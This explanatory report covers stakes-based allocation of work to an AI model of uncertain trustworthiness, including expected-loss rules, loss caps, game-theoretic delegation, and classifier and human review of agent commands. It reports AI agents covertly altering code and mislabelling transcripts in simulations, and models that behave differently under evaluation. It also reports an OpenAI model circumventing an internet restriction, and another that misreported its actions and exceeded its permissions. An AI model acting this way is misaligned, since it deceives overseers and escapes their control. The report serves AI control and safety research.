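# Allocating AI tasks by stakes when a model's trustworthiness is uncertain

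## What the proposal is and the terms it uses

Allocating AI tasks by stakes is a way to get useful work from a capable AI model that nobody can show to be trustworthy. An organisation gives the model only tasks where a failure would do little harm, or where someone would catch it before it did harm. Tasks where a single failure could be disastrous go to people, or to another model that the organisation has better grounds to rely on.

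Such a rule is needed because developers can measure fairly well what a model is able to do, but its motives are much harder to establish. A model that behaves well in a test may share its developer's aims, or it may have recognised the test. Six cyber security agencies from five countries warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that AI agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, instead of only answering questions.) Companies still want to use models for work. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in February 2026 that it was using Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, heavily for coding and data generation. It did not believe that the model had dangerous coherent goals, or that the model could deceive well enough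 to invalidate the company's evidence. If a model could deceive better, a company would lose that assurance but would still want the coding done.

### The proposal in general terms

The organisation can assign a task to an untrusted model, a trusted model or its own staff. Before a task starts, someone estimates how much damage bad work could do before anyone could correct it. If the possible damage is small, or if an easy test of the output would expose bad work, the untrusted model may do the task. Otherwise the task goes to the trusted model if it is capable enough, or to a person if it isn't.

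Several people and institutions have proposed versions of this. In an early one, *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models*, an essay on an online forum for AI alignment research, Buck Shlegeris suggested that a weaker, trusted model could decide which model should answer each query by predicting how much the stronger model would improve the answer and how much risk it would bring. In his examples, a bad network configuration can cause a catastrophe much more easily than a bad answer to a mathematics problem, and mathematics gains more from a clever model. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, focuses on cost and would reserve expensive, specialised agents for the tasks that carry catastrophic risk, which he estimates are under 1% of the total.

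The six agencies more bluntly advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Some American banks seem to be taking a similar approach. According to the Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, which relies on unnamed sources, banks have begun to separate their internal agents from critical systems and block their access to passwords and records. The banks acted after experimental OpenAI models escaped their testing safeguards and gained access to systems at several organisations.

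The banks sort systems rather than tasks, and the agencies worry about hijacked agents and malfunctions as well as bad motives. The practical advice is much the same, because an altered payment record causes the same loss whether the change came from an attacker, a bug or the model's own aims.

### Trusted and untrusted models

A model is untrusted if it is capable enough to do serious harm on purpose and no good evidence rules out that it would. The label describes the state of the evidence, so a model may be entirely well disposed and still count as untrusted, as Shlegeris pointed out in reply to a reader of his essay.

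A trusted model is one that its users judge safe to rely on for a given kind of task, usually because it is too weak to sabotage the task deliberately or because they have vetted it more heavily. To test whether a model is weak enough, Shlegeris proposed that developers ask it how an AI with hidden aims should act, and ask about its own situation, such as how much of the code it writes a human reads before the code runs. If the model does badly even after training on such questions, it is very unlikely to be able to plan a deception. Shlegeris knew of no other reliable method when he wrote the proposal, which used GPT-4 as its example of a current model.

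Under this test, the more capable a model is, the less confident anyone can be that it is unable to deceive, so a company that trusts models because they are weak ends up trusting only its less capable ones. Staff do the trusted work that those models can't, though Shlegeris describes them as an expensive source of trusted labour. One commenter also doubted that the test would hold for later models. Shlegeris had assumed that a dangerous model must think its strategy through in a single forward pass, the one run of the network that produces the next piece of text. A model with enough reinforcement learning (training by reward) might learn to spread its planning over many passes, and a test of what it can work out in one would then be falsely reassuring.

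A model can be trusted in this sense without being competent, because a model that is too weak to sabotage an experiment may also be too weak to run it properly.

### Sabotage and scheming

Sabotage here means deliberately bad work by a model, including holding back effort but not honest error. Anthropic uses the word somewhat differently, for cases where a model with powerful means of action inside an organisation uses them to exploit, manipulate or tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of later catastrophe. Its example is a model that changes the findings of safety research, either by accident or because it has dangerous aims. The accidental case would not be sabotage under the first definition, though it could do the same damage.

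The recent examples all come from simulations. In 2026 Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described AI agents that, in experimental high-stakes scenarios, covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later.

Scheming means pursuing hidden goals while appearing to comply. A scheming model would have a lasting reason to sabotage, but also to do good work whenever bad work might expose it. A model could also sabotage without scheming. For example, it might secretly insert bad code into one project because something in that project triggered it to, without any plan beyond that project.

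### Stakes

The stakes of a task are the largest loss that a failure on it could cause before anyone could correct the failure. They depend on both the size of the damage and how long it would take to notice and undo. An accidental deletion that would be a nuisance with a backup may be disastrous without one.

The definition of stakes does not include the probability of sabotage, and this is much of its appeal. A company that cannot establish a model's motives cannot reliably estimate how likely sabotage is, but it may still be able to estimate the most harm that sabotage would do.

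Most tasks consist of many actions, and a task's stakes are at least as high as those of the most dangerous action the model could take while doing it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs security patches on company devices and has broad write access to the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The organisation never intended deleting logs to be part of the job, but the agent's permissions allowed it, so the task's stakes included the harm that deleting logs could do.

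A series of actions can also have higher stakes than any one of them. An analyst who drops one awkward data point does little harm, but fifty such choices that all favor the same result can reverse a study's conclusion.

An organisation can therefore apply the proposal when deciding who gets a task, or it can hand over the task and hold back particular actions. For systems with several agents, the agencies recommend a version of the second approach, in which more than one agent should approve a moderate-stakes action and a high-stakes action should also need a human's approval. Such approvals protect well against a single dangerous step, but a reviewer who sees each step in isolation may never notice a lean across many steps.

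In a concentrated failure, one action or a few are enough to cause disaster. Diffuse sabotage consists of many small acts of bad work, each nearly harmless and easy to take for an honest mistake. If an organisation judges stakes correctly and keeps to the rule, the untrusted model never gets the opportunity for a concentrated failure, but the low-stakes tasks it receives give it many opportunities for diffuse sabotage.

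### Models with mixed dispositions

Much of the debate about untrustworthy AI has focused on whether a given model is a schemer. That question fits a model that pursues one settled set of aims everywhere, but models may be less consistent. In *Clean vs messy goal-directedness*, part of a longer study of scheming, Joe Carlsmith contrasts two kinds of system. One appears to pursue a goal but relies on brittle rules of thumb that fail when the inputs change slightly. The other adapts to new circumstances and keeps promoting the goal. He regards this as a spectrum and suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle.

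A model in the middle could have mixed dispositions, meaning it would tend to behave well in some contexts and badly in others, so neither "safe" nor "unsafe" would fully describe it. Evaluators already look for such differences. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, tested whether models behaved differently when asked to help with safety research than with ordinary research, such as improving a model's performance in mathematics.

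A single verdict of safe or unsafe works badly for a model that behaves well in some contexts and badly in others. A company that judged the model unsafe would lose all the work it does well, and a company that judged it safe would be exposed wherever it behaves badly. Sorting tasks by stakes lets the company decide where it can rely on the model without settling whether the model is a schemer. The company doesn't even need to predict which contexts will bring out bad behaviour, as long as bad behaviour would do little harm on every task it hands over. This requires less than proving that the model has good character, and a company might actually be able to do it.

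### Four tasks at an AI company

Suppose an AI company has a new model it does not trust, an older and weaker model it does trust, and a limited number of staff. Four tasks arrive on the same morning.

One task is to format a report. The worst likely outcome is a mangled table, which the next reader will notice and someone can fix in minutes. The untrusted model can do this task, provided it works on a copy and has no access to anything else. The older model could probably do it too, so the choice can depend on price and convenience.

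Another task is to prove a lemma, a small theorem used in proving a larger one, and to write the proof in a form that a computer program can check line by line. Finding the proof may be too hard for both the older model and most of the staff, but the program can check it quickly and will reject a false step whatever the motive behind it. Proving the lemma is therefore a checkable task, meaning one whose output people can test for correctness, before anyone relies on it, with much less work than producing it takes, so it goes to the untrusted model. A member of staff should still confirm that the formal statement is the lemma the company wanted.

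The company also has to change who can access the server that holds the new model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and the company can't undo that. A single wrong entry in the permissions list could let it happen, which makes this a case of concentrated failure. Staff therefore keep the task, perhaps working from a draft by the older model. The company loses very little by not using the new model here, because editing a permissions list requires care but little exceptional ability.

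The first three tasks are easy to sort because the dangerous one needs little capability and the one that needs a great deal is easy to check. The fourth task needs a capable model and has no easy check. The company wants to run a safety experiment to find out whether a new training method makes its models less likely to deceive their users, and it will adopt the method if it does. Someone must choose the test questions, write and run the code, decide which runs were faulty and interpret the rest.

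None of these steps looks dangerous, and nothing breaks if one goes wrong. The harm comes later, when the company acts on a false result and releases a model that it would otherwise have held back. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* starts from this threat, in which an AI research assistant inside a leading AI company sabotages research on safety, security or alignment, and so increases the risk from current and future models. The company can't count on catching the sabotage by reading the work afterwards. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) found that auditors struggle to do this with records of safety research. However, current models do not appear to sabotage research on their own.

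The experiment should therefore go to the staff or the older model, given its stakes. But the older model may not be capable enough, and there are few staff. If the company keeps all such work from its best model, its safety research may fall behind the systems it studies, which is also dangerous.

Some researchers think research of this sort could count as low-stakes under the right conditions. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, on questions that would take a person 5 to 15 days. The agent works for a fixed period, say 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The agent has few ways to affect the world, and the resets limit how many actions it can coordinate. The developers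 also keep training it through debate, a method in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a human judges between them. The authors exclude questions that involve value judgements, keep to topics where they expect people to have less systematic bias, and assume the agent is not extremely superhuman.

These conditions deal well with what the agent might do inside the data centre. They deal less well with the paper it produces, because a false finding does harm when it leaves the building and people believe it. For the paper, the argument rests on the debate training, which is meant to keep the share of dishonest answers low, and on a setting that can tolerate that share. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind. Their sketch does show that an experiment's stakes depend on how its result is used. If a model's public release depends on one study,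 the study's stakes are about as high as those of the release. The same study might count as low-stakes if it were one of twenty and other people had to reproduce its result before the company acted on it.

### What the proposal depends on

The experiment reveals both assumptions behind the proposal. One is that someone can judge a task's stakes from its description, before any work is done. A judge who considered the experiment one step at a time would label it safe, which would be a miss. The miss rate is the share of truly high-stakes or dangerous cases that a judge labels as safe. An overly cautious judge makes the opposite error and sends report formatting to the staff. The false alarm rate is the share of truly safe cases that a judge labels as high-stakes or dangerous, and if it is high, the company gets little use out of its best model. The assumption holds only if some judge, human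 or machine, can keep both rates low enough.

The other assumption is that low-stakes failures add up to little damage even when there are many of them. Buhl and colleagues adopt the researcher Paul Christiano's condition for a low-stakes setting, which is that a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. A company that follows the proposal may give its untrusted model thousands of tasks a day that each meet this condition. Whether the company is safe then depends on what the model could do with all of them together.

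## The rule for deciding who gets a task

Sorting tasks by stakes requires a limit above which the stakes are too high for the untrusted model. A company can find this limit for a given task by comparing what it expects to gain from using the untrusted model with what it expects to lose.

### The expected-loss rule

Let D be the extra value of giving a task to the untrusted model instead of the trusted side (the trusted model or the staff), if the untrusted model works in good faith. D includes better work, faster work and lower cost, minus the price of any check and losses from the model's honest mistakes. Let p be the chance that the model sabotages this kind of task, c the chance that a check catches the sabotage in time, and L the task's stakes, meaning the loss in dollars if the check doesn't. All four are estimates, and a company can get p, c and L badly wrong.

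The company suffers the loss only if the model sabotages the task and the check misses it. The chance of that is p(1 − c), so the expected loss is p(1 − c)L. The trusted side makes errors too. If E is the loss the company should expect from those errors, it avoids E by delegating, and it should delegate when

D > p(1 − c)L − E.

E is easy to forget. If staff often get a task badly wrong, a model that might sabotage it could still be the safer choice.

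Suppose D is $200, p is 1%, and E is small enough to ignore. Without a check, the company should delegate if L is below $20,000, because 1% of L is then less than $200. A check that catches 90% of sabotage lowers the chance of uncaught sabotage to 0.1% and raises the limit to $200,000. If the staff's own errors would cost $100 on average, both limits rise by half, to $30,000 and $300,000.

Without E, the limit is D divided by p(1 − c), so improving an already good check raises the limit a great deal. Adding a check that catches half of all sabotage only doubles the limit, but improving a check from catching 90% to catching 99% multiplies it by ten.

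### When the chance of sabotage is uncertain

In practice a company will not know that p is 1%. It might believe only that p is somewhere between 0.1% and 10%, a range of a factor of 100. The limit on L then varies by the same factor:

| Chance of sabotage | Limit without a check | Limit with a 90% check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |
| 1% | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| 10% | $2,000 | $20,000 |

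Without a check, the untrusted model should get any task with stakes below $2,000 and no task with stakes above $200,000, wherever p lies in its range. The uncertainty about p affects only the tasks in between. The stakes of a company's tasks can differ by much more than a factor of 100. A mangled table in a report wastes a few minutes of someone's time, while stolen model weights could cost billions. Many tasks probably fall below $2,000 or above $200,000, so a company can sort them without a good estimate of p.

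For tasks inside the band, the company should use its average estimate of p rather than the middle figure of 1%, because the expected loss is proportional to p. If it thinks 0.1% and 10% are equally likely, its average estimate is 5.05%, and the limit without a check is about $3,960, a fifth of the limit at 1%. The high figure affects this result far more than the low one.

For the highest-stakes tasks, the rule requires more than anyone could show. If using the untrusted model for the change to the permissions list that protects a model's weights would save $20, and a theft would cost $1 billion, the rule would allow this only if the chance of uncaught sabotage were below one in 50 million. No company could afford enough tests to establish that about a model that might recognise the tests.

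### Why some losses need a cap

An average is a good guide for a company that takes the same gamble many times and can absorb the bad results, but not when the company couldn't recover from a loss. Suppose L is $100 million and the chance of uncaught sabotage is one in a million. The expected loss is $100, which is less than the $200 gain, so under the rule the company should delegate. After 10,000 such tasks, it will have gained about $2 million and run a 1% risk of losing $100 million. That loss would bankrupt a company worth $50 million, so later gains couldn't make up for it. Other people would bear whatever part of the loss the company couldn't pay.

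The one-in-a-million figure is a guess. If the true chance is one in 10,000, the expected loss is $10,000 per task, far more than the company gains. This error costs more as L grows, and if L has no upper bound, no positive chance of sabotage is small enough to accept.

A company therefore needs a cap on L as well as a limit on expected loss. If L is above the cap, the untrusted model doesn't get the task, however low the expected loss looks. The cap should depend on what the company and the people it could harm could recover from.

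The rule should also account for failures that occur together. If p reflects doubt about the model's motives, giving it a thousand tasks at 1% each may mean a 1% chance that the model is hostile and sabotages hundreds of them, rather than that it sabotages about ten. The average could be the same, but the worst outcome is much worse. One response is to limit how many cases the model can influence.

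### Delegating to a friend or a foe

*Friend or Foe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Liang (2025), analyses that response mathematically. It considers a user who doesn't know whether an AI wants to help them or to do as much harm as it can without being detected.

In the main example, a risky treatment works for 40% of patients and fails for 60%. The hospital gains one point for each patient it treats successfully, loses one for each it treats in vain, and gets nothing for each it leaves untreated. It gives the AI a fact about each patient that splits them into groups of 40% and 60%, but nobody at the hospital knows how this fact relates to the treatment. The AI reports the relation, and the hospital treats any group whose reported chance of success is at least 50%.

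In the best case, the 40% group contains exactly the patients who would benefit, and the AI reports this truthfully. The hospital treats them and scores an average of 2/5 of a point per patient in the population. In the worst case, the groups are the same, but the AI falsely reports that the treatment never works in the 40% group and works for two thirds of the 60% group. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report is consistent with everything the hospital knows. The hospital treats the 60% group, none of whom benefit, and scores −3/5.

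The hospital can avoid this risk by telling the AI nothing. Without further information it treats nobody, because a 40% chance of success is too low, and it scores 0 in both cases. Fudenberg and Liang call this the distrust point and the full 40/60 split the trust point.

The hospital can hedge between these two options by giving the AI a fact that singles out just under 20% of the patients. The AI can get those patients treated by reporting that they would all benefit, but it can't get the rest treated. At least half of the rest would have to benefit, and since they make up more than 80% of the population, that would exceed the 40% of all patients known to benefit. So the best case is about 1/5 and the worst about −1/5.

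The choices with these best-case and worst-case scores form a frontier, meaning that the hospital can raise one score only by lowering the other. Moving from distrust to the hedge raises the best-case score by 1/5 and lowers the worst-case score by 1/5. Moving from the hedge to full trust raises the best-case score by another 1/5 but lowers the worst-case score by 2/5.

The point where the hospital should stop depends on how much weight it puts on the worst case. Fudenberg and Liang suggest treating this weight as the probability that the AI is hostile. In the 40/60 example, the hospital should trust the AI fully if that probability is below one third, hedge if it is between one third and one half, and exclude the AI if it is above one half.

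The result is simpler when fewer than a third of patients would benefit. If 25% would benefit, giving the AI a fact that separates 1% of patients from the rest allows it to cause the mistreatment of at most 1%. If 30% would benefit and the hospital will accept mistreating 10% of its patients, the facts it gives the AI should single out no more than 10% in total. This limits how many patients the AI can affect, even though the hospital can't make it use the information properly.

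In this simpler case, a hospital that considers only average outcomes would switch from full trust to none once the probability of hostility passed one half. Partial trust suits a hospital with a fixed limit on how many patients may come to harm, the kind of cap described above. A company with a thousand similar decisions to make could likewise let the untrusted model influence only fifty of them.

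### The 2026 version

In the June version of *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026), the hospital instead fixes in advance what share of each patient group will get the treatment, and the AI chooses the patients. A hostile AI can still choose badly but can no longer increase the number treated. In the 40/60 example, a quota of 40% limits the worst case to −2/5, compared with −3/5 under the earlier arrangement. The paper shows that the hospital never does better under that arrangement than under the new one.

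Quotas alone only reduce the hospital's exposure. If the AI's information is unrestricted, every point the hospital adds to the best case still lowers the worst case by a point. To improve this trade-off, the hospital has to restrict what the AI can work out about the patients.

In the new example, the treatment works for 4/9 of a group of patients, and the hospital gives the worst case a weight of 5/8. With unrestricted information and a quota of 4/9, the best case is 4/9 and the worst is −4/9. The weighted score is −1/9, so the hospital would do better to treat nobody. The hospital could instead cut the quota to 1/6 and give the AI information that lets it identify patients who are certain to benefit, but not any set of patients whose chance of benefiting is below one third. A friendly AI then chooses only patients who benefit, for a score of 1/6. The worst a hostile AI can do is choose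 patients of whom a third benefit, for a score of −1/18. The weighted score is now 1/36, so using the AI is worthwhile.

This is a clever result, but it's hard to know which real data would have the required property. Fudenberg and Liang let the hospital freely choose the limits on the information, and they leave deriving such limits from real data to future work.

The two versions also differ on how a hospital should reduce its use of the AI as it becomes more cautious. In the 2025 version, the hospital stops using the AI for every group at once when the weight it puts on the worst case passes one half. In the 2026 version, it stops group by group, starting where its own knowledge comes closest to settling whether the treatment will work. In an example with three age groups, the treatment works for 10% of patients over 75, 70% of those between 40 and 75, and about 44% of those under 40.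 The hospital stops relying on the AI for the oldest group first and for the youngest last. The closer a group's chance of successful treatment is to 50%, the better the hospital can protect that group by restricting the AI's information.

This suggests that a company should start by giving AI the close decisions, such as which of two equally promising experiments to run next. Sorting tasks by stakes alone would not identify these decisions.

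### What the analysis leaves out

The analysis's biggest omission for allocating tasks is that it ignores differences in stakes. In the 2025 version, the harm from a wrong treatment equals the benefit from a right one, so the hospital can reasonably trust an AI that has a 30% chance of being hostile. In the $200 example without a check, the $20,000 loss is a hundred times the gain, so the company should stop delegating when the chance of sabotage reaches 1%. An extension in the 2026 version allows a wrong treatment to do more harm than a right one does good, but the stakes are the same for every patient, and no single mistake can ruin the hospital. The analysis is therefore most useful for a batch of tasks with similar, limited stakes, after a cap has removed the dangerous ones.

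The hospital also makes its decision only once. If it dealt with the AI repeatedly, it would see results and learn something about the AI. Fudenberg and Liang point out that delegating early would then be a useful test, at the risk of early harm. How much the hospital would learn depends on whether good behaviour on small tasks predicts good behaviour on large ones, and a hostile AI might cooperate until the stakes were high enough to make betrayal worthwhile.

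Both versions assume that the AI is either entirely friendly or entirely hostile. The paper leaves models with mixed dispositions, or "partial alignment", for later. The worst case would also take very bad luck, because the information must be as useful as possible and a hostile AI must know exactly how to use it against the hospital. The negative scores are limits on how badly things could go, and an actual hostile model with weak information would do less damage.

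### Probability, severity and reach

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) breaks down the harm in each case, whereas Fudenberg and Liang vary the number of cases the AI can influence. Nagaraj and Lee work for the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, and they call the work preliminary. They adapt the formula banks use to estimate the expected loss on a loan, which multiplies the probability that the borrower defaults by the share of the debt the bank would lose and by the amount owed. For an AI agent, they multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by its reach, which they call its blast radius.

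Nagaraj and Lee calculate the chance of at least one harmful action as 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the chance of a harmful action at each step and T is the number of steps before someone reviews the work. If h is one in a thousand, the result is about 1.2% after 12 steps and 9.5% after 100. When h is small, doubling the number of steps slightly less than doubles the risk, although Nagaraj and Lee write that it more than doubles it. Long unsupervised runs are still much riskier than short ones.

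Severity is the size of the damage multiplied by the share that the organisation can't recover. The recoverable share is the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. If these are 90% and 80%, the organisation recovers 72% of the damage on average. Estimating the two chances separately is more careful than using a single figure for the check, because staff may catch a problem in time but be unable to fix it.

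Reach covers the records, accounts, systems or money that the action could affect, including anything the agent could access with permissions it doesn't normally use.

Splitting L up like this shows a company what it can change when a task is over the limit. It can stop the agent for review sooner, keep better backups or narrow its access, which may make the task safe enough to delegate. The split also explains why one model can be acceptable for some jobs and not others. Nagaraj and Lee would treat an agent that makes irreversible payments with little review very differently from one that drafts internal memos, even if both run on the same model.

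However, the factors don't vary independently. An attacker who takes over an agent makes harmful actions more likely, hides them from review and extends what the agent can reach. In a simulation of customer-service sessions, Nagaraj and Lee found an average financial loss of $1,775 per session, compared with $838 when they multiplied the averages of the three factors. Attacks occurred in 3% of sessions but accounted for 98% of the worst 1%. They chose the numbers for illustration rather than fitting them to a real system, so the size of the gap means little, but the simulation shows that multiplying averages can underestimate the loss when the factors rise together.

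Deliberate sabotage could produce the same pattern without an outside attacker. Suppose a company has a perfect check for 90% of its tasks and none for the rest, and its model sabotages 1% of all tasks. If the model did this at random, the company would miss one sabotaged task in every thousand tasks. If the model sabotaged only unchecked tasks, the company would miss ten in every thousand, as many as if it had no checks. A company relying on the average catch rate of 90% would then set a limit of $200,000 when the right figure for the whole set was $20,000, so it has to estimate p and c together for each kind of task.

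### Whether prevention can be replaced

Nagaraj and Lee use their framework to argue that neither review nor reversibility can replace prevention when harm is irreversible. Prevention here means making a dangerous action impossible for the agent, for instance by denying it a permission.

Their proof concerns an agent that might make an irreversible transfer of at least $50,000. In the worst scenario they consider, this happens in about 0.59% of sessions. The organisation requires losses in the worst 1% of sessions to average no more than $2,500. Even if review and reversibility eliminated every other kind of loss, the bad transfers would still make up more than half of that worst 1% and bring its average loss to at least $29,700. In the simulation, the average was about $148,000. No amount of spending on review or backups can meet the limit, so the organisation has to prevent the transfers.

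In an earlier simulation, a design without prevention passed when the measure was the loss that 99% of sessions stayed below, but failed when it was the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions. The first measure can leave out rare disasters completely, which is a good reason not to base a cap on it.

The argument about reversibility is sound but almost true by definition, since nobody can reverse an action that is truly irreversible.

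The argument about review is weaker. Nagaraj and Lee openly assume that review has no effect on the irreversible transfers, so their conclusion that review can't stop them follows directly from that assumption. Their own earlier simulation allows review to block 90% of the harmful actions it examines, including transfers. With enough review, the chance of an unblocked transfer fell to about 0.066% per session, within the organisation's 0.1% tolerance. Review clearly reduced the risk, but it was inadequate at a million sessions a year, when that rate would still mean about 660 disasters.

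A reviewer can stop a transfer if it needs their approval first, but not by reading the log afterwards. Nagaraj and Lee classify sending irreversible actions through a separate channel with its own authorisation as prevention, though many people would call it review. On this reading, the disagreement is partly about words, and the remaining claim is that detecting an irreversible action after it has happened doesn't help.

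Monitoring can detect a problem quickly and still not lead anyone to stop it in time. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model got around a restriction on its internet access during training. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for roughly another two and a half hours. An irreversible action in that time would have counted as uncaught under the expected-loss rule, because c includes only sabotage that someone stops in time.

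The company can also use the rule to estimate how good advance review has to be. With D at $200 and p at 1%, an irreversible loss of $1 million requires a reviewer who catches 98% of sabotage, which is demanding but perhaps possible for some tasks. A loss of $100 million requires 99.98%, or no more than one miss in 5,000. For losses of that size, the company should either remove the permission or give the task to someone else, as Nagaraj and Lee conclude, even without their assumption. Their conclusion is too strong for smaller irreversible losses.

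Giving the task to someone else also has risks. If the agent can't make the transfer, an employee may have to, and employees also make mistakes and occasionally steal. Nagaraj and Lee include prevention as a cost per unit but do not model the errors of whoever takes over, which are E in the expected-loss rule. Denying the agent permission prevents the loss only if nobody else makes the transfer.

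### Giving the task to nobody

The rule so far only compares the untrusted model with the trusted side, but a company can also leave the task undone. This is the right choice when, no matter who does the task, the expected loss is larger than the task's value. Deleting old backups to save $200 in storage is probably such a task.

When the trusted side can't do the work, the alternative to using the untrusted model is leaving the task undone, so D is the full value of the task instead of a modest improvement. If that value is $20,000, the limit on L without a check rises from $20,000 to $2 million. The arithmetic is right, but following it makes the company more likely to use the untrusted model for difficult work that no one else can do, where errors may also be hardest to spot. A cap that doesn't depend on D guards against this. Leaving work undone can also do harm, for instance if nobody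 repairs a known security flaw.

A developer can apply the option to a whole model. OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and tended to do more than it had permission to do, without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

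The model had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Mint describes a choice for OpenAI between making the model more persistent and making sure it didn't do anything unsafe or unauthorised. In the rule's terms, this persistence raised both D and the expected loss.

Allocating tasks by stakes is especially difficult when a model tends to exceed its permissions, because the stakes of even a trivial task then depend on everything the model can reach. OpenAI could have limited the harm by releasing the model without access to tools, but it had designed the model for long tasks with little human help, so removing the tools would also have removed most of the benefit. Jain's reference to a bar also suggests a rule closer to a cap than to a comparison of averages.

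When OpenAI withheld the model, its customers probably lost only the difference between it and GPT-6 Astra, which they could still use. GPT-6 Astra is not a trusted model either. OpenAI had placed it at the "critical" level for cyber security, and Britain's AI Security Institute found it more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

Mint reports that OpenAI went further after the September training incident, which involved a different model, and stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had taken more precautions. Meanwhile, weaker models or staff did the work that those models would have done with tools inside the company, or it was left undone.

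The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was narrower. It kept the model from the public, but Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI will keep refining the underlying model while it investigates what went wrong. OpenAI's researchers therefore still have to decide which tasks to give the model.

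## How accurately stakes can be judged before a task runs

The expected-loss rule and the cap both require a value for L, the task's stakes. The examples so far have assumed one. In practice, someone has to estimate L from a description of the task before work starts, and that estimate determines who gets the task.

### What a judge has to go on

Before a task starts, a judge can read the request, look up the tools and permissions the model will have, and find out where the work will take place and who will use the result, but can't see the work itself. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, describe a user with a nearly full disk who asks an AI agent to free up space. The agent causes harm when it deletes files without checking whether they matter. A judge can't tell from the routine-sounding request that the agent will do this or which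 files it will choose.

A judge can learn more about the stakes from an agent's permissions than from the request, because the permissions limit what can go wrong. If the agent can only move files to a folder from which the user can restore them, the worst outcome is that the user loses an afternoon. If it can delete anything on a shared server, the judge should assume that it might, and set the stakes by how bad it would be to lose everything on the server.

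Judging a task by the worst outcome its permissions allow works well when those permissions are narrow, but they are often broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on permissions in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By June 2026, 5% of its active command-line users had allowed it to run any shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) without asking, and another 43% had set rules with much the same effect. Such permissions allow almost anything to happen, so a judge relying on them would have to rate every task as high-stakes.

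Permissions also don't reflect the harm a result can do once people act on it, as with the safety experiment described earlier. The judge can learn about that harm only by asking what the result is for.

A judge could put a firm limit on the stakes by setting narrow permissions for each task instead of reading broad ones. Models do not yet do this reliably. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reviews AuthBench, a benchmark in which models must work out what access a task needs before it runs. Even the most capable models withheld access that the task required and granted access that it didn't. The paper also describes tests of ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, that found substantial excess access. The errors increased when requests were incomplete or the task was not clearly defined, as is often true of requests at work.

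### Fixed lists of high-stakes settings

An organisation could avoid much of this judgement by listing in advance the settings where the untrusted model may not work. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety company Apollo Research, offer a partial list, intended to reduce the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Stix and colleagues focus on a model's surroundings because researchers don't agree on which capabilities would make it dangerous in this way, or at what level.

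Their framework covers deployment context, affordances and permissions. Affordances are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, such as an internet connection, and permissions determine what it may do with them. For example, an agent may be able to reach a social media site but not be allowed to post there. For each affordance, they recommend asking whether the task needs it and then considering every action it would make possible.

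A deployment context combines an environment with a use case. Transcribing archive documents for the military and helping to select targets share an environment, but only the targeting is high-stakes. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction would probably have severe effects and the setting is so complex, or leaves so little time to respond, that one failure could set off others. They suggest starting with critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. They would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, regardless of the benefits and safeguards.

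A list is easy to apply, and fatigue doesn't affect it as it does a human reviewer's judgment, but there is little evidence behind this one. The entries for infrastructure and the military each rest on two scenarios from the literature, and the entry for AI research rests largely on how much attention the field gets from companies and researchers. The list is also meant for losses on a national scale, so it could omit a setting where a small company might lose its only customer database.

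The AI company with four tasks has the opposite problem. All its work is AI research and development, so a list of environments would send even the report formatting to the staff. Stix and colleagues avoid this by including the use case, but then someone has to judge each task's use case. The list can set an outer boundary, but a person or a model still has to do most of the sorting within it.

### People and a classifier on the same commands

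Much of the evidence on how well people and models judge stakes in advance comes from a single feature of Claude Code. The agent can ask its user to approve each action, or it can run in auto mode, where a classifier, itself a Claude model, allows or blocks each action before the agent takes it. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, ran most of the tests. The tests also cover only single actions that the agent is about to take, when the judge can read the exact command. Judging a whole task beforehand is harder because there is no command to read yet.

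For its August 2026 study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%).

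Requiring approval from both the classifier and the testers would have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%, because the testers caught just 6 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed.

Fatigue probably explains part of the testers' poor result. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of requests, which suggests that many click without reading.

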